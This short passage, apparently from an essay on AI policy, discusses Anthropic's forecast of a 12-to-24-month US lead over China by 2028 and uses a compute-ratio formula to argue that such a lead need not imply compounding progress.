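Anthropic predicts that the American lead will be 12 to 24 months by 2028 and still growing, but only if the government stops chip smuggling, restricts the use of data centers abroad and curbs distillation. It cites a study in which stricter controls give the United States 11 times China's compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, two isolated labs with that ratio would be 19 months apart if they had equal labor and their inputs doubled every year. A lead of 12 to 24 months could therefore arise without compounding, if the labs stopped learning from each other. It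 would be evidence of compounding only if it kept growing for several years after the compute ratio stopped changing.
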